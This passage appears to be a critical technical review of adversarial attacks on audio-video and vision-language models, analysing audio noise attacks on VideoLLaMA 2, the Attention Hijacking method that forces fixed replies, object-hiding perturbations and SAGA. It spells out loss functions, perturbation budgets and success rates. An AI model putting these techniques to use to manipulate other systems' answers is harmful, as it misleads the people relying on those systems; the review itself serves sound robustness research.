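The same uncertainty affects the last ten layers, where every attack succeeded about 2% of the time. Perhaps the noise couldn't shift attention that deep in the network, or perhaps it did, but the answer no longer depended on attention there because earlier layers had already copied the evidence elsewhere.

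### How much the training matters

The answer-likelihood attack comes last in the main comparison, but it did far better in other runs. Each step uses one training clip.

| Training clips | Steps | Success rate on AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121,000 | 36.76% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 64.07% |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 87.00% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 10.27% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.16% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 78.82% |
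| 10,000 | 500,000 | 93.15% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 1.93% |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 73.64% |

The figure in the main comparison comes from the run with 2,000 clips and 300,000 steps (150 epochs). The best run in the table reached 93.15%, higher than the encoder attack and close to the combined attack, so aiming at the answer can be an effective way to change it.

Hussain and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the length of the optimisation. Longer training did help whenever they kept the training set the same, but length can't fully explain the 10.27%, because three runs with fewer steps did much better. Success isn't simply related to the size of the training set either. With 200,000 steps, the attack succeeded on 64% of the answers when it trained on 1,000 clips, 79% with 10,000 and less than 2% with 20,000. The optimisation may just have got stuck in the 2,000-clip run.

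The rise is also abrupt. With 10,000 clips, doubling the number of steps raised the success rate from 2% to 79%. This is roughly what one would expect from a loss whose gradient is tiny while the model is confident. The search makes little progress until some of the model's answers become wrong, and then it speeds up. A comparison that stops every attack at the same epoch can therefore measure one just before its success rate jumps and another well after.

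The encoder attack's results also varied a lot. In a separate test of size limits, Hussain and colleagues trained the attack until the loss stopped improving. It reached 49.2% with a limit of 0.3, 51.89% with 0.7 and 73.51% with 1.0. All three runs lasted more than 200 epochs but fell short of the 89.12% in the main comparison. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.7 added less than three percentage points, while raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 added more than 21. A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the search at 0.7 probably missed better solutions.

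Some of the ranking holds despite these doubts. Even the weakest of these encoder attacks beat the best AVQA results of the video-attention, randomised-attention and hidden-state attacks, though not those of the attack that drew attention to the sound. A well-trained attack on the answer beat all of the encoder attacks. The weaker attention attacks might also improve sharply with more training, but the comparison of training lengths used only the loss on the answer.

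### How loud the noise is

The limits on the added sound are large by the standards of image attacks. An image budget of 4/255 lets each colour value change by up to 1.6% of its range. The sound limits run from 0.3 to 1.0 on a waveform between −1 and 1, which is 15% to 50% of its range. At 1.0, the noise alone can reach full volume.

A limit sets only the maximum loudness of the noise, so Hussain and colleagues measured its actual loudness with the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, or SI-SNR. This measure splits the altered recording into a rescaled copy of the original and a remainder, and compares their energies in decibels. At 0 decibels the noise has as much energy as the original sound, and negative values mean it has more. They also tested the perturbations on Whisper, a speech recognition system not used to create them. The last column gives the rise in Whisper's word error rate,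 which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Loss | SI-SNR | Noise energy relative to original | Rise in Whisper's word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | −11.48 dB | 14.1 times | 97.2 points |
| All six combined | −6.23 dB | 4.2 times | 49.1 points |
| Encoder similarity | −1.77 dB | 1.5 times | 95.9 points |
| Less attention to video | −1.02 dB | 1.3 times | 10.0 points |
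| Randomised attention | 0.05 dB | 1.0 times | 6.2 points |
| More attention to sound | 0.33 dB | 0.9 times | 4.7 points |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.56 dB | 0.9 times | 3.6 points |

None of these attacks adds only faint noise. The one with the 96% success rate adds noise with about four times the energy of the original sound. Hussain and colleagues say in their abstract that attacks can succeed with little perceptual distortion, which they define as an SI-SNR of at least 0 decibels and an LPIPS of at most 0.08. Only three of the seven attacks meet the SI-SNR condition, and the most successful of those three, which draws attention to the sound, has a success rate of 56%.

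LPIPS measures how much two images differ in the features that an image network extracts from them. Hussain and colleagues applied it to spectrograms, where the seven attacks scored between 0.06 and 0.22. A low score means that the two spectrograms have similar features, but a listener might still hear noise as strong as the recording itself.

Loudness doesn't explain which attacks work. The attack that draws attention to the sound and the one that randomises attention produced noise within 0.3 decibels of each other, but their success rates were 56% and 17%. This is about the closest the study comes to comparing attacks at matched volume, and it is good evidence that the choice of loss matters. The attack on the answer likelihood produced by far the loudest noise and had the lowest success rate in the main comparison.

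Hussain and colleagues' figures don't fit well with their conclusion that Whisper responds mainly to the strength of the distortion. The encoder and video-attention perturbations differ by less than one decibel, but the encoder perturbation added 96 points to Whisper's error rate and the video-attention perturbation added 10. The combined perturbation was louder than the encoder perturbation but did only about half as much damage. Something else about the encoder perturbation must harm speech recognition, perhaps the frequencies at which it is strongest.

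The answer-likelihood perturbation left Whisper almost unable to recognize speech, but it made only about a tenth of VideoLLaMA 2's correct answers wrong. For many AVQA questions, VideoLLaMA 2 can presumably answer from the picture or a rough impression of the sound.

### Other datasets

The perturbations depend heavily on the data used to make them. The combined attack, trained on AVQA, fell from 96.03% there to 13.80% on Music-AVQA. Training on Music-AVQA instead gave these results:

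| Loss | Music-AVQA | AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder similarity | 89.07% | 2.30% | 24.55% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 55.32% | 2.20% | 21.93% |
| Answer likelihood | 16.60% | 2.00% | 30.88% |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the encoder attack was almost equally successful on AVQA and Music-AVQA. The hidden-state attack succeeded 15% of the time on AVQA and 55% on Music-AVQA, another sign that its low rank in the main comparison is not a fixed property of the target. All three perturbations trained on Music-AVQA had success rates of about 2% on AVQA, the same as the attacks on the last layers and the training runs that had barely begun. This seems to be roughly the success rate of ineffective noise.

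Hussain and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to acoustic differences between music and everyday sounds. The two datasets also differ in their questions and the kinds of answers required, so acoustics may be only part of the reason.

On AVSD, the combined attack trained on AVQA had a success rate of 59.48%. The answers are free descriptions, and a language model, gpt-oss-20b, judges each one correct or incorrect against captions and dialogue written by people. An attack succeeds if the judge accepts the description of the clean clip and rejects that of the altered one. Even the music-trained perturbations, which had almost no effect on AVQA, had success rates of 22% to 31% on AVSD. A small change in wording or one wrong detail can change the verdict, so part of the 59% probably reflects ordinary variation in the descriptions rather than a failure to understand the clip.

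### Other models and real rooms

To test transfer between models, Hussain and colleagues made perturbations with the answer-likelihood loss on VideoLLaMA 2 and on two models from the Qwen family, which use a different kind of audio encoder. They then tested each perturbation on all three models.

| Model under attack | Noise made on VideoLLaMA 2 | Noise made on Qwen 2.5 Omni | Noise made on Qwen 3 Omni |
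|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 10.27% | 1.97% | 1.80% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 4.61% | 5.10% | 3.80% |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 3.62% | 1.12% | 4.40% |

They read this as evidence that the attacks exploit features specific to each model. The test is too weak to show that, because these perturbations hardly worked even on the models they were made for. A perturbation with a 93% success rate on VideoLLaMA 2 would have made a much better test.

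The encoder results are more informative but harder to interpret. Hussain and colleagues measured how much each encoder perturbation changed the direction of other encoders' vectors, including those of PANNs, everyday-sound recognition networks used only for testing. Their text and table disagree on which encoder each perturbation came from. On the most natural reading of the table, noise made on VideoLLaMA 2's encoder lowered the cosine similarity to 0.50 on that encoder, 0.62 on PANNs, 0.77 on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 0.96 on Qwen 3 Omni.

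Noise made on Qwen 3 Omni's encoder lowered the similarity only to 0.93 on that encoder, but to 0.70 on VideoLLaMA 2's. This may mean that Qwen 3 Omni's encoder is hard to disturb and VideoLLaMA 2's is easy. If so, the encoder attack's 89% success rate might be largely due to VideoLLaMA 2's encoder, and encoder attacks on other models could do considerably worse.

All of these attacks add the noise digitally, whereas an attacker in the same room would have to play it through a loudspeaker. The final version of the study approximates this with room impulse responses, which capture how a room echoes and changes the sound of a short click, and can be used to simulate how any recording would sound there. Hussain and colleagues report that the attacks remain effective under these conditions. The simulation leaves out some difficulties of real playback, such as background noise and variation among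 loudspeakers and microphones.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, played adversarial noise through the air to models that take in sound and text, such as Qwen2-Audio. They found that this background noise could significantly degrade the models' responses during a conversation. This makes a loudspeaker attack on an audio-video model more plausible, but such a model may be able to answer from the picture when the sound is corrupted.

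## How far attention and accuracy moved in those attacks

Two of the three attacks on attention seem to have reduced VideoLLaMA 2's accuracy only slightly. Hussain and colleagues report that the model answered 95.6% of AVQA questions correctly with clean sound, 92.0% when the noise pushed attention away from the video, and 91.0% when it randomised attention. But the noise may not have moved attention very far, and the two accuracies don't fit the success rates reported for the same attacks, so the small drops are weak evidence that the answers hardly depend on attention.

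The table lists the average attention to sound and video tokens alongside the accuracies. Hussain and colleagues normalised the attention figures by the number of layers and tokens.

| Loss | Attention to sound | Attention to video | AVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean sound) | 9.01 | 15.50 | 95.6% |
| Answer likelihood | 9.55 | 14.94 | 85.0% |
| Randomised attention | 10.51 | 14.65 | 91.0% |
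| Encoder similarity | 13.55 | 13.96 | 11.0% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 13.55 | 14.43 | 79.5% |
| Less attention to video | 14.03 | 13.49 | 92.0% |
| More attention to sound | 21.49 | 13.85 | 41.0% |
| All six combined | 29.23 | 13.30 | 3.9% |

### How much attention moved

The attack on video attention lowered it from 15.50 to 13.49, or by 13%. The combined attack lowered it by only 14%. Altering the sound may add little because the sound can't affect tokens that come before it in the sequence. If the model still gives the video 87% of the usual attention, it can probably still use most of what the video contains. A small drop in accuracy would then reflect a weak manipulation and wouldn't show that attention to the video is unimportant.

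The same attack had a larger effect on attention to the sound, which rose by 56% although the loss had no term for it. The attack that directly targeted the sound raised attention to it by 139% and lowered attention to the video by 11%. The two attacks therefore reduced attention to the video by similar amounts and differed mainly in how much they increased attention to the sound. Reported accuracy was 92% under the first attack and 41% under the second.

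The attacks give mixed evidence on whether attention to corrupted sound causes the failures. Hussain and colleagues see support for that idea in the combined attack, which more than tripled attention to the sound and succeeded 96% of the time. But the encoder attack succeeded 89% of the time while raising attention to the sound less than the video-attention attack did.

The encoder attack had a success rate of 89% and the video-attention attack 19%, although average attention was similar under both. Across the 28 layers, average attention to the sound ranged from 8.08 to 26.36 under the encoder attack and from 8.57 to 26.47 under the video-attention attack. The ranges for the video were also similar, and the two noises differed in loudness by less than a decibel. Average attention therefore can't explain the gap in success rates. A likelier explanation is that the encoder attack did more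 damage to the sound vectors, so the same amount of attention brought in worse information. The averages could still hide differences between heads, or in which sound tokens received the attention.

Testing whether the randomised-attention attack worked would require comparing the attention patterns token by token, or measuring how evenly each token spread its attention. Total video attention is the wrong measure because a head could move all of that attention from one corner of the frame to another without changing the total.

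The layer figures help to explain why attacks on the last ten layers alone almost always failed. With clean sound, average attention to the sound is between about 5 and 17, depending on the layer. When the attack drew attention to the sound in all layers, every layer averaged at least 19.50, so noise can raise attention to the sound even in the last layers. This makes it more likely that the answer no longer depends much on attention there, although the attacks on those layers alone may have failed to shift it.

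### Logits or weights

It isn't clear what the attention figures measure. Hussain and colleagues call them logits in the table's caption and attention mass in the text beside it, and their appendix defines attention mass as a sum of weights. Whether the fall from 15.50 to 13.49 is small depends on which description is right.

If the figures are attention weights, Hussain and colleagues cannot have divided the total weight by the number of tokens giving attention. Each token gives out a total weight of 1 per head, and VideoLLaMA 2's language model has 28 heads per layer, so the figures for sound and video would add up to at most 28. Under the combined attack they add up to 42.5. The figures could still be weights if the divisor was the number of tokens receiving attention. In that case, 15.50 is the total weight that an average video token receives in a layer, and the fall to 13.49 is a loss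 of 13%.

If the figures are logits, percentages mean little, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Under the video-attention attack, the figure for sound went from 6.49 below the figure for video to 0.54 above it, a change of 7.03. If the figures are averages over heads, this multiplies the weight of a typical sound token, relative to a typical video token, by e^7.03, or about 1,100. If they are sums over 28 heads, the change is only 0.25 per head and the factor is about 1.3.

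The table gives this factor for two of the attacks under each reading.

| What the figures measure | Less attention to video | More attention to sound |
|---|---|---|
| Weight received per token | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Logits summed over heads | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Logits averaged over heads | 1,100 | 1.4 million |

The factors for logits are only rough guides because they treat every token as average, while a few tokens with high logits can take most of the weight in a head. The attention figures are probably weights rather than logits, since the standard code for this family of language models returns attention after the softmax. If so, the attack on video attention was fairly weak.

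The ambiguity also affects the randomised-attention attack, whose loss applies a softmax to the attention values. That makes sense for logits, but if the code used weights, which have already been through a softmax, a second one would flatten them. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, a token with a weight of 0.9 would end up with about 0.0025, compared with 0.001 if attention were spread evenly. The loss would be nearly the same for focused and even attention, which could explain why the attack had so little effect.

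### Accuracies that don't match the success rates

If the accuracy under attack and the success rate come from the same answers to the same questions, the success rate determines the accuracy except for the number of originally wrong answers that the attack corrects. For the video-attention attack, the accuracy must then lie between 0.956 × 0.8128 = 0.777, if the attack corrects none of those answers, and 0.777 + 0.044 = 0.821, if it corrects all of them. The reported accuracy is 0.920, which is above this range.

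Counting answers gives the same result. Out of 2,000 questions, the model originally answered about 1,912 correctly and 88 incorrectly. A success rate of 18.72% means that about 358 correct answers became wrong. Even if all 88 wrong answers became right, the model would have 270 fewer correct answers, a drop of 13.5 percentage points, whereas the reported drop is 3.6 points, or 72 answers.

| Loss | Success rate | Possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
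|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 10.27% | 85.8–90.2% | 85.0% |
| Encoder similarity | 89.12% | 10.4–14.8% | 11.0% |
| Less attention to video | 18.72% | 77.7–82.1% | 92.0% |
| More attention to sound | 56.21% | 41.9–46.3% | 41.0% |
| Randomised attention | 17.24% | 79.1–83.5% | 91.0% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 15.13% | 81.1–85.5% | 79.5% |
| All six combined | 96.03% | 3.8–8.2% | 3.9% |

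Only the results for the encoder and combined attacks fall within the possible range. Three others are outside it by less than two points, which a slightly different set of test questions could explain. The video-attention and randomised-attention attacks are the two that seemed to show that accuracy barely depends on attention. Their results are outside the range by 9.9 and 7.5 points, which is too much for ordinary sampling error with 2,000 questions.

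The accuracies and success rates may come from different training runs, which could differ by this much given how sensitive the results were to random initialisation. Otherwise at least one of the figures must be wrong. The abstract of Hussain and colleagues' final version repeats the maximum success rate of 96% but gives no accuracies, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

An accuracy of 92.0% would imply a success rate between 3.8% and 8.4%, not far above the roughly 2% that seems typical of ineffective noise. If the published success rate is right instead, the attack lowered accuracy by at least 13.5 points, and the randomised-attention attack would have lowered it by at least 12.1 points. Neither attack is good evidence that accuracy stays the same when attention shifts.

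### Small drops on Music-AVQA

On Music-AVQA, where clean accuracy was 80.7%, all seven attacks caused small drops. The three attention attacks lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 4.9 points, the encoder attack by 6.0 and the attack on the answer by 6.4, so a small drop on this dataset is not specific to attacks on attention.

The main reason is probably that these perturbations were trained on AVQA and transfer poorly. The encoder attack trained on Music-AVQA itself had an 89% success rate, which implies that accuracy fell by at least 52 points. Hussain and colleagues reported no attention attack trained on that dataset, so it is unknown how far one could lower accuracy.

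The Music-AVQA accuracies agree with the success rates, and they show that a small drop in accuracy can occur even when many answers change. The encoder noise turned 10.4% of all answers from right to wrong and 4.4% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 6.0 points. The sound-attention and randomised-attention attacks both had a success rate of 9.81%, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points in one case and 4.9 in the other because they corrected different numbers of wrong answers.

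Altered sound can have a larger effect on Music-AVQA even when the sound wasn't trained on that dataset. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, mixed synthetic speech suggesting a wrong answer into the clips. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy fell by 10.8 points on questions about the picture, 2.1 on questions about the sound and 13.3 on questions that needed both. This was a different model, and meaningful speech is a different kind of attack from optimised noise, but the results show that an average over all questions can hide large differences between question types.

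### Confidence in the wrong answers

Hussain and colleagues also measured VideoLLaMA 2's confidence in its answers, using the exponential of the average log-probability of the generated tokens. They included only clips on which the attack had succeeded. Under the combined attack, average confidence on AVQA fell from 0.93 in the original answers to 0.85 in the wrong ones. Drawing attention to the sound lowered confidence the most, from 0.94 to 0.71. On AVSD, where the answers are free descriptions, confidence changed by at most 0.01.

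They conclude that such failures are hard to detect from the model's confidence. The averages only partly support this because they don't show how much the two sets of confidence values overlap. If clean confidence rarely fell below 0.9, a threshold could still catch many wrong answers.

The clean confidence values also suggest how wide the answers' margins were. The combined attack broke nearly every correct answer, so the average for those answers, 0.93, is close to the model's usual confidence when it is right. The answers broken by the randomised-attention and answer-likelihood attacks had lower clean confidence, at 0.80 and 0.82, as one would expect from weak attacks, which should mostly break answers with narrow margins. But the answers broken by the video-attention attack had an average clean confidence of 0.94, so narrow margins probably don't explain its successes.

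### What a conclusive experiment would need

A fair comparison would stop each attack once it had moved attention by a set amount, then compare accuracy. It should measure attention from the token that produces the answer, because much of the attention summed over all tokens may never affect the answer. Chen and Ghadiyaram measured it this way, averaging over heads, layers and output steps. The content of the audio tokens would still differ, so the experimenter would also have to apply the altered attention weights to a run on clean input.

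Each attack also needs several random seeds. Hussain and colleagues used 20 to 25 GPU-hours per training run and about 2,500 for the whole study. Running all seven losses with five seeds each would take 700 to 875 GPU-hours, about a third of that total.

Hussain and colleagues also did not report results for random noise of the same loudness, which is a necessary control. A useful second baseline would be the bell recording that started every search, to show how much the optimisation added. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested unoptimised sound on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. Random noise raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy by 0.3 points and unrelated speech lowered it by 0.4, while speech that recited a wrong answer lowered it by 28.8. Extra sound alone need not lower accuracy much, but the noise in the VideoLLaMA 2 attacks may have been louder relative to the original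 recording.

The baseline matters for attention as well as accuracy. Hussain and colleagues found that all seven attacks lowered Qwen 2.5 Omni's attention to the video by 10% to 18%, while its attention to the sound changed by less than 4%. They had optimised the attention losses only on VideoLLaMA 2, so the effect on Qwen 2.5 Omni can't depend on targeting that model's attention. The answer-likelihood attack lowered attention to the video the most, but made only about 5% of that model's correct answers wrong. Perhaps any loud noise lowers attention to the video by about this much. If so, much of the 13% fall in VideoLLaMA 2 may not have come from the attention loss.

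The experimenter should also record the scores of the possible answers. Chen and Ghadiyaram looked at 28 WorldSense questions that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered correctly both with and without misleading speech. They applied the model's output layer to the hidden states at layer 25, near the end of the network. In 27 cases, adding the speech had raised the score of the wrong answer named in the speech relative to the other wrong answers.

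## Attacks that steer attention in order to change the output

An attacker who wants a particular answer can add a loss on attention to the usual loss on the answer. The added loss has little effect on the success rate for the question used to build the attack, but it can make the attack work on other questions. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, it raised the success rate on unrelated questions from 14.0% to 99.6%, while the rate on the original question was 100% with or without it.

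In 2022, before multimodal chat models appeared, Lovisotto and colleagues compared attention losses with output losses on vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on attention. A classifier always performs the same task, so they couldn't test what happens when a user changes the question.

### One image, many questions

An attacker can alter a photograph so that a model replies "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." to a harmless question. The basic method uses projected gradient descent to raise the probability of that reply. It often works for the question used during optimization, but a different question about the same photograph may get a normal answer.

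Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in InternVL-2.5, an open model with eight billion parameters. During the search for the attack image, most attention heads continued to give the question more attention than the image while the model produced its reply, but a few heads in the middle layers gradually shifted towards the image. When the researchers paired the finished image with a new question, this shift persisted if the attack still worked and largely disappeared if it failed.

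But a failed attack also produces a different reply. The words of a normal description may attend to the question more than the words of a refusal do, so the missing shift could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

Their attack, Attention Hijacking, tries to produce the shift deliberately. It adds this penalty to the output loss:

$$L_{\text{attention}}=\sum_{(l,h)}\sum_{y}\max\left(0,\;r-\frac{\bar{A}^{(l,h)}_{\text{image}\to y}}{\bar{A}^{(l,h)}_{\text{text}\to y}+\tau}\right)^{2}$$

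The fraction is the ratio of average attention on image tokens to average attention on text tokens, for response token y in head h of layer l. The small constant τ prevents division by zero. With the threshold r at 1.5, a ratio of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a ratio of 1.2 gives a penalty of 0.09. A ratio of 1.5 or more gives no penalty, so the search can then optimize mainly for the reply.

Wang and colleagues apply the penalty to 40% of the heads, chosen at random, in every layer. The perturbation budget is 16/255. They search with the original question and two rephrasings, then test with the original, five new rephrasings and five questions written for other images. The five target replies range from "None." to a 17-word sentence, and an attempt succeeds only if the model's reply matches the target exactly.

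The table compares their attack with plain gradient descent and with VMA, an earlier attack on the output that uses the Adam optimiser. Each value is an average over the five target replies for 100 images.

| Model | Attack | Original question | Rephrased | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | Plain gradient | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| | VMA | 94.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
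| LLaVA-1.5 | Plain gradient | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| | VMA | 98.8% | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Plain gradient | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| | VMA | 85.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | Plain gradient | 96.4% | 83.1% | 29.6% |
| | VMA | 98.0% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% |

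On InternVL-2.5, Attention Hijacking beats the plain attack by only five points on the original question but by 92 points on unrelated ones. On LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, it also seems to help a lot on the original question. But VMA does about as well in those cases without an attention term in its loss, so most of that gain probably comes from better optimisation.

VMA uses better optimisation than the plain attack, but it did worse on unrelated questions on all four models, which suggests that it fits the image more closely to the question used in the search. Attention Hijacking also did much better than the plain attack on images from a second dataset, VQAv2, where it succeeded on 59% to 87% of unrelated questions, compared with 4% to 25%.

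### What the attention term contributes

Attention Hijacking adds three parts to the plain attack: an attention loss, extra questions during the search, and a step size that shrinks by a factor of ten every 100 steps. The step size shrinks because, with fixed steps, the search tends to alternate between success and failure near the end. Wang and colleagues removed each of these parts in turn, using InternVL-2.5 and the single target reply "Sorry, I cannot assist with it."

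| Version | Original question | Rephrased | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Without the extra questions | 100% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| Without shrinking steps | 90.0% | 86.7% | 74.7% |
| Without the attention loss | 100% | 90.7% | 14.0% |

The attention loss makes no difference on the original question, adds nine points on rephrasings, and adds almost 86 points on unrelated questions. The shrinking steps account for all of the improvement on the original question.

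A momentum-based attack that used the extra questions, but had neither shrinking steps nor an attention loss, reached 24.0% on rephrasings and 14.2% on unrelated questions. An attack with shrinking steps but no attention loss reached 90.7% and 14.0%. A more stable search therefore seems enough to make an attack work on new wordings of the same question, but not on a different question. The 24.0% is uncertain, though, because Wang and colleagues report conflicting results for the same momentum attack without extra questions: 14.2% on rephrasings in one comparison and 52.6% in another, apparently with the same settings.

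The effect also depends on how heavily the attacker weights the attention loss. With a weight of 0.001, the success rate on unrelated questions was 23.4%. It rose to 88.8% at 0.01 and 99.6% at 1, then fell slightly at higher weights. Raising the threshold r far above 1.5 also reduced success, probably because the search then prioritized meeting the attention threshold over producing the reply.

Wang and colleagues also tried three other attention losses. Maximising the ratio with no threshold gave 93.3% on unrelated questions. Requiring the average image weight to exceed the average text weight by 0.02 gave 73.0%. A model that divides an image into hundreds of tokens can never meet that requirement, because the weights sum to 1 and the average image weight is below 0.02 when there are more than 50 image tokens. This loss therefore never stops competing with the output loss.

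The last alternative pushed each response token's attention toward an even spread over the image, with none on the text. It reached only 20.0% on unrelated questions and 70.6% on rephrasings, and the second figure is lower than with no attention loss. This result hardly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that all three alternatives confirm the importance of moving attention. An even spread may be too strict a target, since it prevents the model from concentrating on the patches where the perturbation works best. The paper doesn't report how far each loss moved attention, which would be useful to know.

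The penalty worked best when applied to all layers together. When applied to a single layer, it generally gave better results on new questions if that layer was early or middle rather than late. Similarly, Hussain and colleagues found that attacks on attention in the last ten layers of VideoLLaMA 2 almost always failed.

### Why less attention to the question would help

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through the margin, here the next target token's lead over its closest competitor. If a user replaces question q with q′, they argue, the margin Δ changes by at most

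$$|\Delta(q')-\Delta(q)|\le C\sum_{j\in\text{text}}A_j$$

where Aⱼ is the weight on text token j and C is a constant that depends on the model. The less attention the response gives to the question, the less a new question can disturb it. Meanwhile, the output loss has filled the image tokens with content that favours the target reply, so attention to them raises the margin.

The derivation covers only the information a response token gets directly from the question. Earlier response tokens have also attended to the question and can pass on information about it, but the derivation treats their contribution as fixed. It also assumes that the model is almost linear. The derivation makes the mechanism plausible but does not prove that it operates in the trained model.

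On this account, attention amplifies content that the attacker has already put into the image. Hussain and colleagues' results are consistent with this: drawing attention to corrupted sound made far more answers wrong than pushing attention away from the video. One could test this directly by taking an image from the plain attack, asking an unrelated question, and raising the attention weights on the image by hand. If the target reply returned, a lack of attention to the image would explain why the plain attack fails on unrelated questions.

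The attention loss helps much less when the attack changes the text prompt. The attacker optimises a set of prompt vectors while keeping the image fixed, and the loss rewards attention to the text. Without the attention loss, the resulting prompt already worked with 91.0% of unrelated images, which left little room for improvement. Adding the loss raised that to 98.0%.

### What a narrow attack does to accuracy

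An image can fully control a model's answer to one question yet do limited damage to its accuracy on others. Wang and colleagues tested this with POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture. They used "No, there is nothing in the image" as the target reply, and another language model judged whether each answer was wrong.

Without an attack, 22% of the answers were wrong. At a budget of 16/255, both the plain attack and Attention Hijacking caused wrong answers to every question used in the search. On five other questions about each image, the plain attack raised the error rate to only 39.6%, while Attention Hijacking raised it to 95.6%. A test with only one question per image would miss this difference.

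The attack also needs access to the model. When Wang and colleagues tested images made on InternVL-2.5 against the other three models, neither their attack nor the plain attacks transferred well. They suggest that the attention pattern their attack creates may not carry over to a model with a different encoder and layers.

### Hiding one object

An attacker can also steer attention away from part of an image. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) propose using this to protect privacy. A person would alter a photo so that a model overlooks one object but still describes the rest.

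The attack works on the image encoder and doesn't use the language model's gradients. For the set R of tokens inside the chosen region, it minimises

$$L=\sum_{l=1}^{L_{\max}}\sum_h\left(\sum_i\sum_{j\in R}A^{(l,h)}_{ij}+\lambda\sum_{j\in R}\lVert v^{(l,h)}_j\rVert\right)$$

The first term is the attention mass on the region in the first L_max layers. The second is the length of the region's value vectors, which limits how much those tokens contribute even when they receive attention. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested the terms separately and together on 1,000 ImageNet photos, asking each model whether the labelled object was in the image. The models found every object before the attack, and the table shows how often they still found it afterwards.

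| Model | Attention only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.0% | 58.3% | 1.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 14.1% | 10.65% | 6.1% |

Attacking attention alone hides most objects on all three models. But on InstructBLIP, adding the attention term to the value term changes almost nothing. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suspect that the softmax makes the gradients of the attention weights smaller than those of the values, and that the value term therefore dominates the search.

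LLaVA's 7.0%, which looks like the best evidence that attention itself matters, comes from an attack that targets only the encoder's first layer. Even if no token attended to the region in that layer, the residual connection would carry the region's hidden states forward, and later layers could read them. The lost attention therefore can't fully explain why the object disappears. The perturbation must also have changed what the region's tokens contain. The main tests set no limit on the perturbation's size, so it could be large enough to do this.

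With a limit of 20/255, the combined attack was much weaker. BLIP-2 still found 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues stopped each search once the model no longer reported the object, so the main figures don't show whether the object would have stayed hidden if the search had continued.

They compared their method with PRM, an attack that pushes the encoder's patch vectors away from their original values, and restricted PRM to the chosen region. Without a size limit, PRM left 13.5% of objects detectable on LLaVA, 17.5% on InstructBLIP and 14.3% on BLIP-2. Attacking attention alone hid objects better on LLaVA, worse on InstructBLIP and about equally well on BLIP-2, so it isn't generally stronger than attacking the encoder's output.

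The method preserves the rest of the caption less well than its purpose suggests. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues converted captions from before and after the combined attack into vectors and compared their directions. With one widely used sentence encoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for LLaVA and 0.30 for the other two models. The hidden regions covered 62% to 63% of the image on average, so even a perfect attack would change the caption considerably. Captions of photos with the region blanked out would have been a useful baseline.

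Their results by depth don't show that attention in the deepest layers is unimportant. BLIP-2 found 6.1% of the objects when the loss covered the first 24 layers, but 65.4% when it covered 32. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain that tokens in the deepest layers no longer correspond to particular patches, as their attention maps suggest. But the images from the 32-layer attack were almost identical to the originals, and the searches finished faster, so the search may have stopped before it changed much.

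### Choosing where to perturb

An attack can also use attention without including it in its loss. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGA, an attack that uses attention to choose which parts of an image to alter first. SAGA makes a model describe the image as something else, such as two giraffes beside a building.

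SAGA first prompts an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to describe the original image. It records the layer 29 attention from the description's content words to each image patch. From this map it selects about 30 regions, starting with small areas of high attention and moving to larger ones. It then alters each region for about ten steps to make the image more similar to the target caption, as measured by three CLIP models. The attacker needs no access to the model under attack.

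To check whether attention marks sensitive regions, Kwak and colleagues took one gradient step inside each of 1,000 random crops. Crops with more attention tended to produce larger changes in the loss, and this held in most layers of the three models they examined.

They also measured attention in Qwen3-VL-8B before and after an attack on only the 10% of patches that received the most attention. Each region's share of the total attention to the image can be calculated from their average weights per patch.

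| Region | Share before | Share after | Change in weight per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked patches (top 10%) | 39% | 20% | −50% |
| Next 10% | 10% | 14% | +43% |
| Remaining 80% | 51% | 65% | +27% |

If the attack changed only the logits of the attacked patches, the softmax would raise all other weights by the same percentage, here about 32%. The measured increases were 43% and 27%, so other logits must have changed too, as Kwak and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the lost attention went to the remaining 80% of the image, although the next most attended patches gained more per patch.

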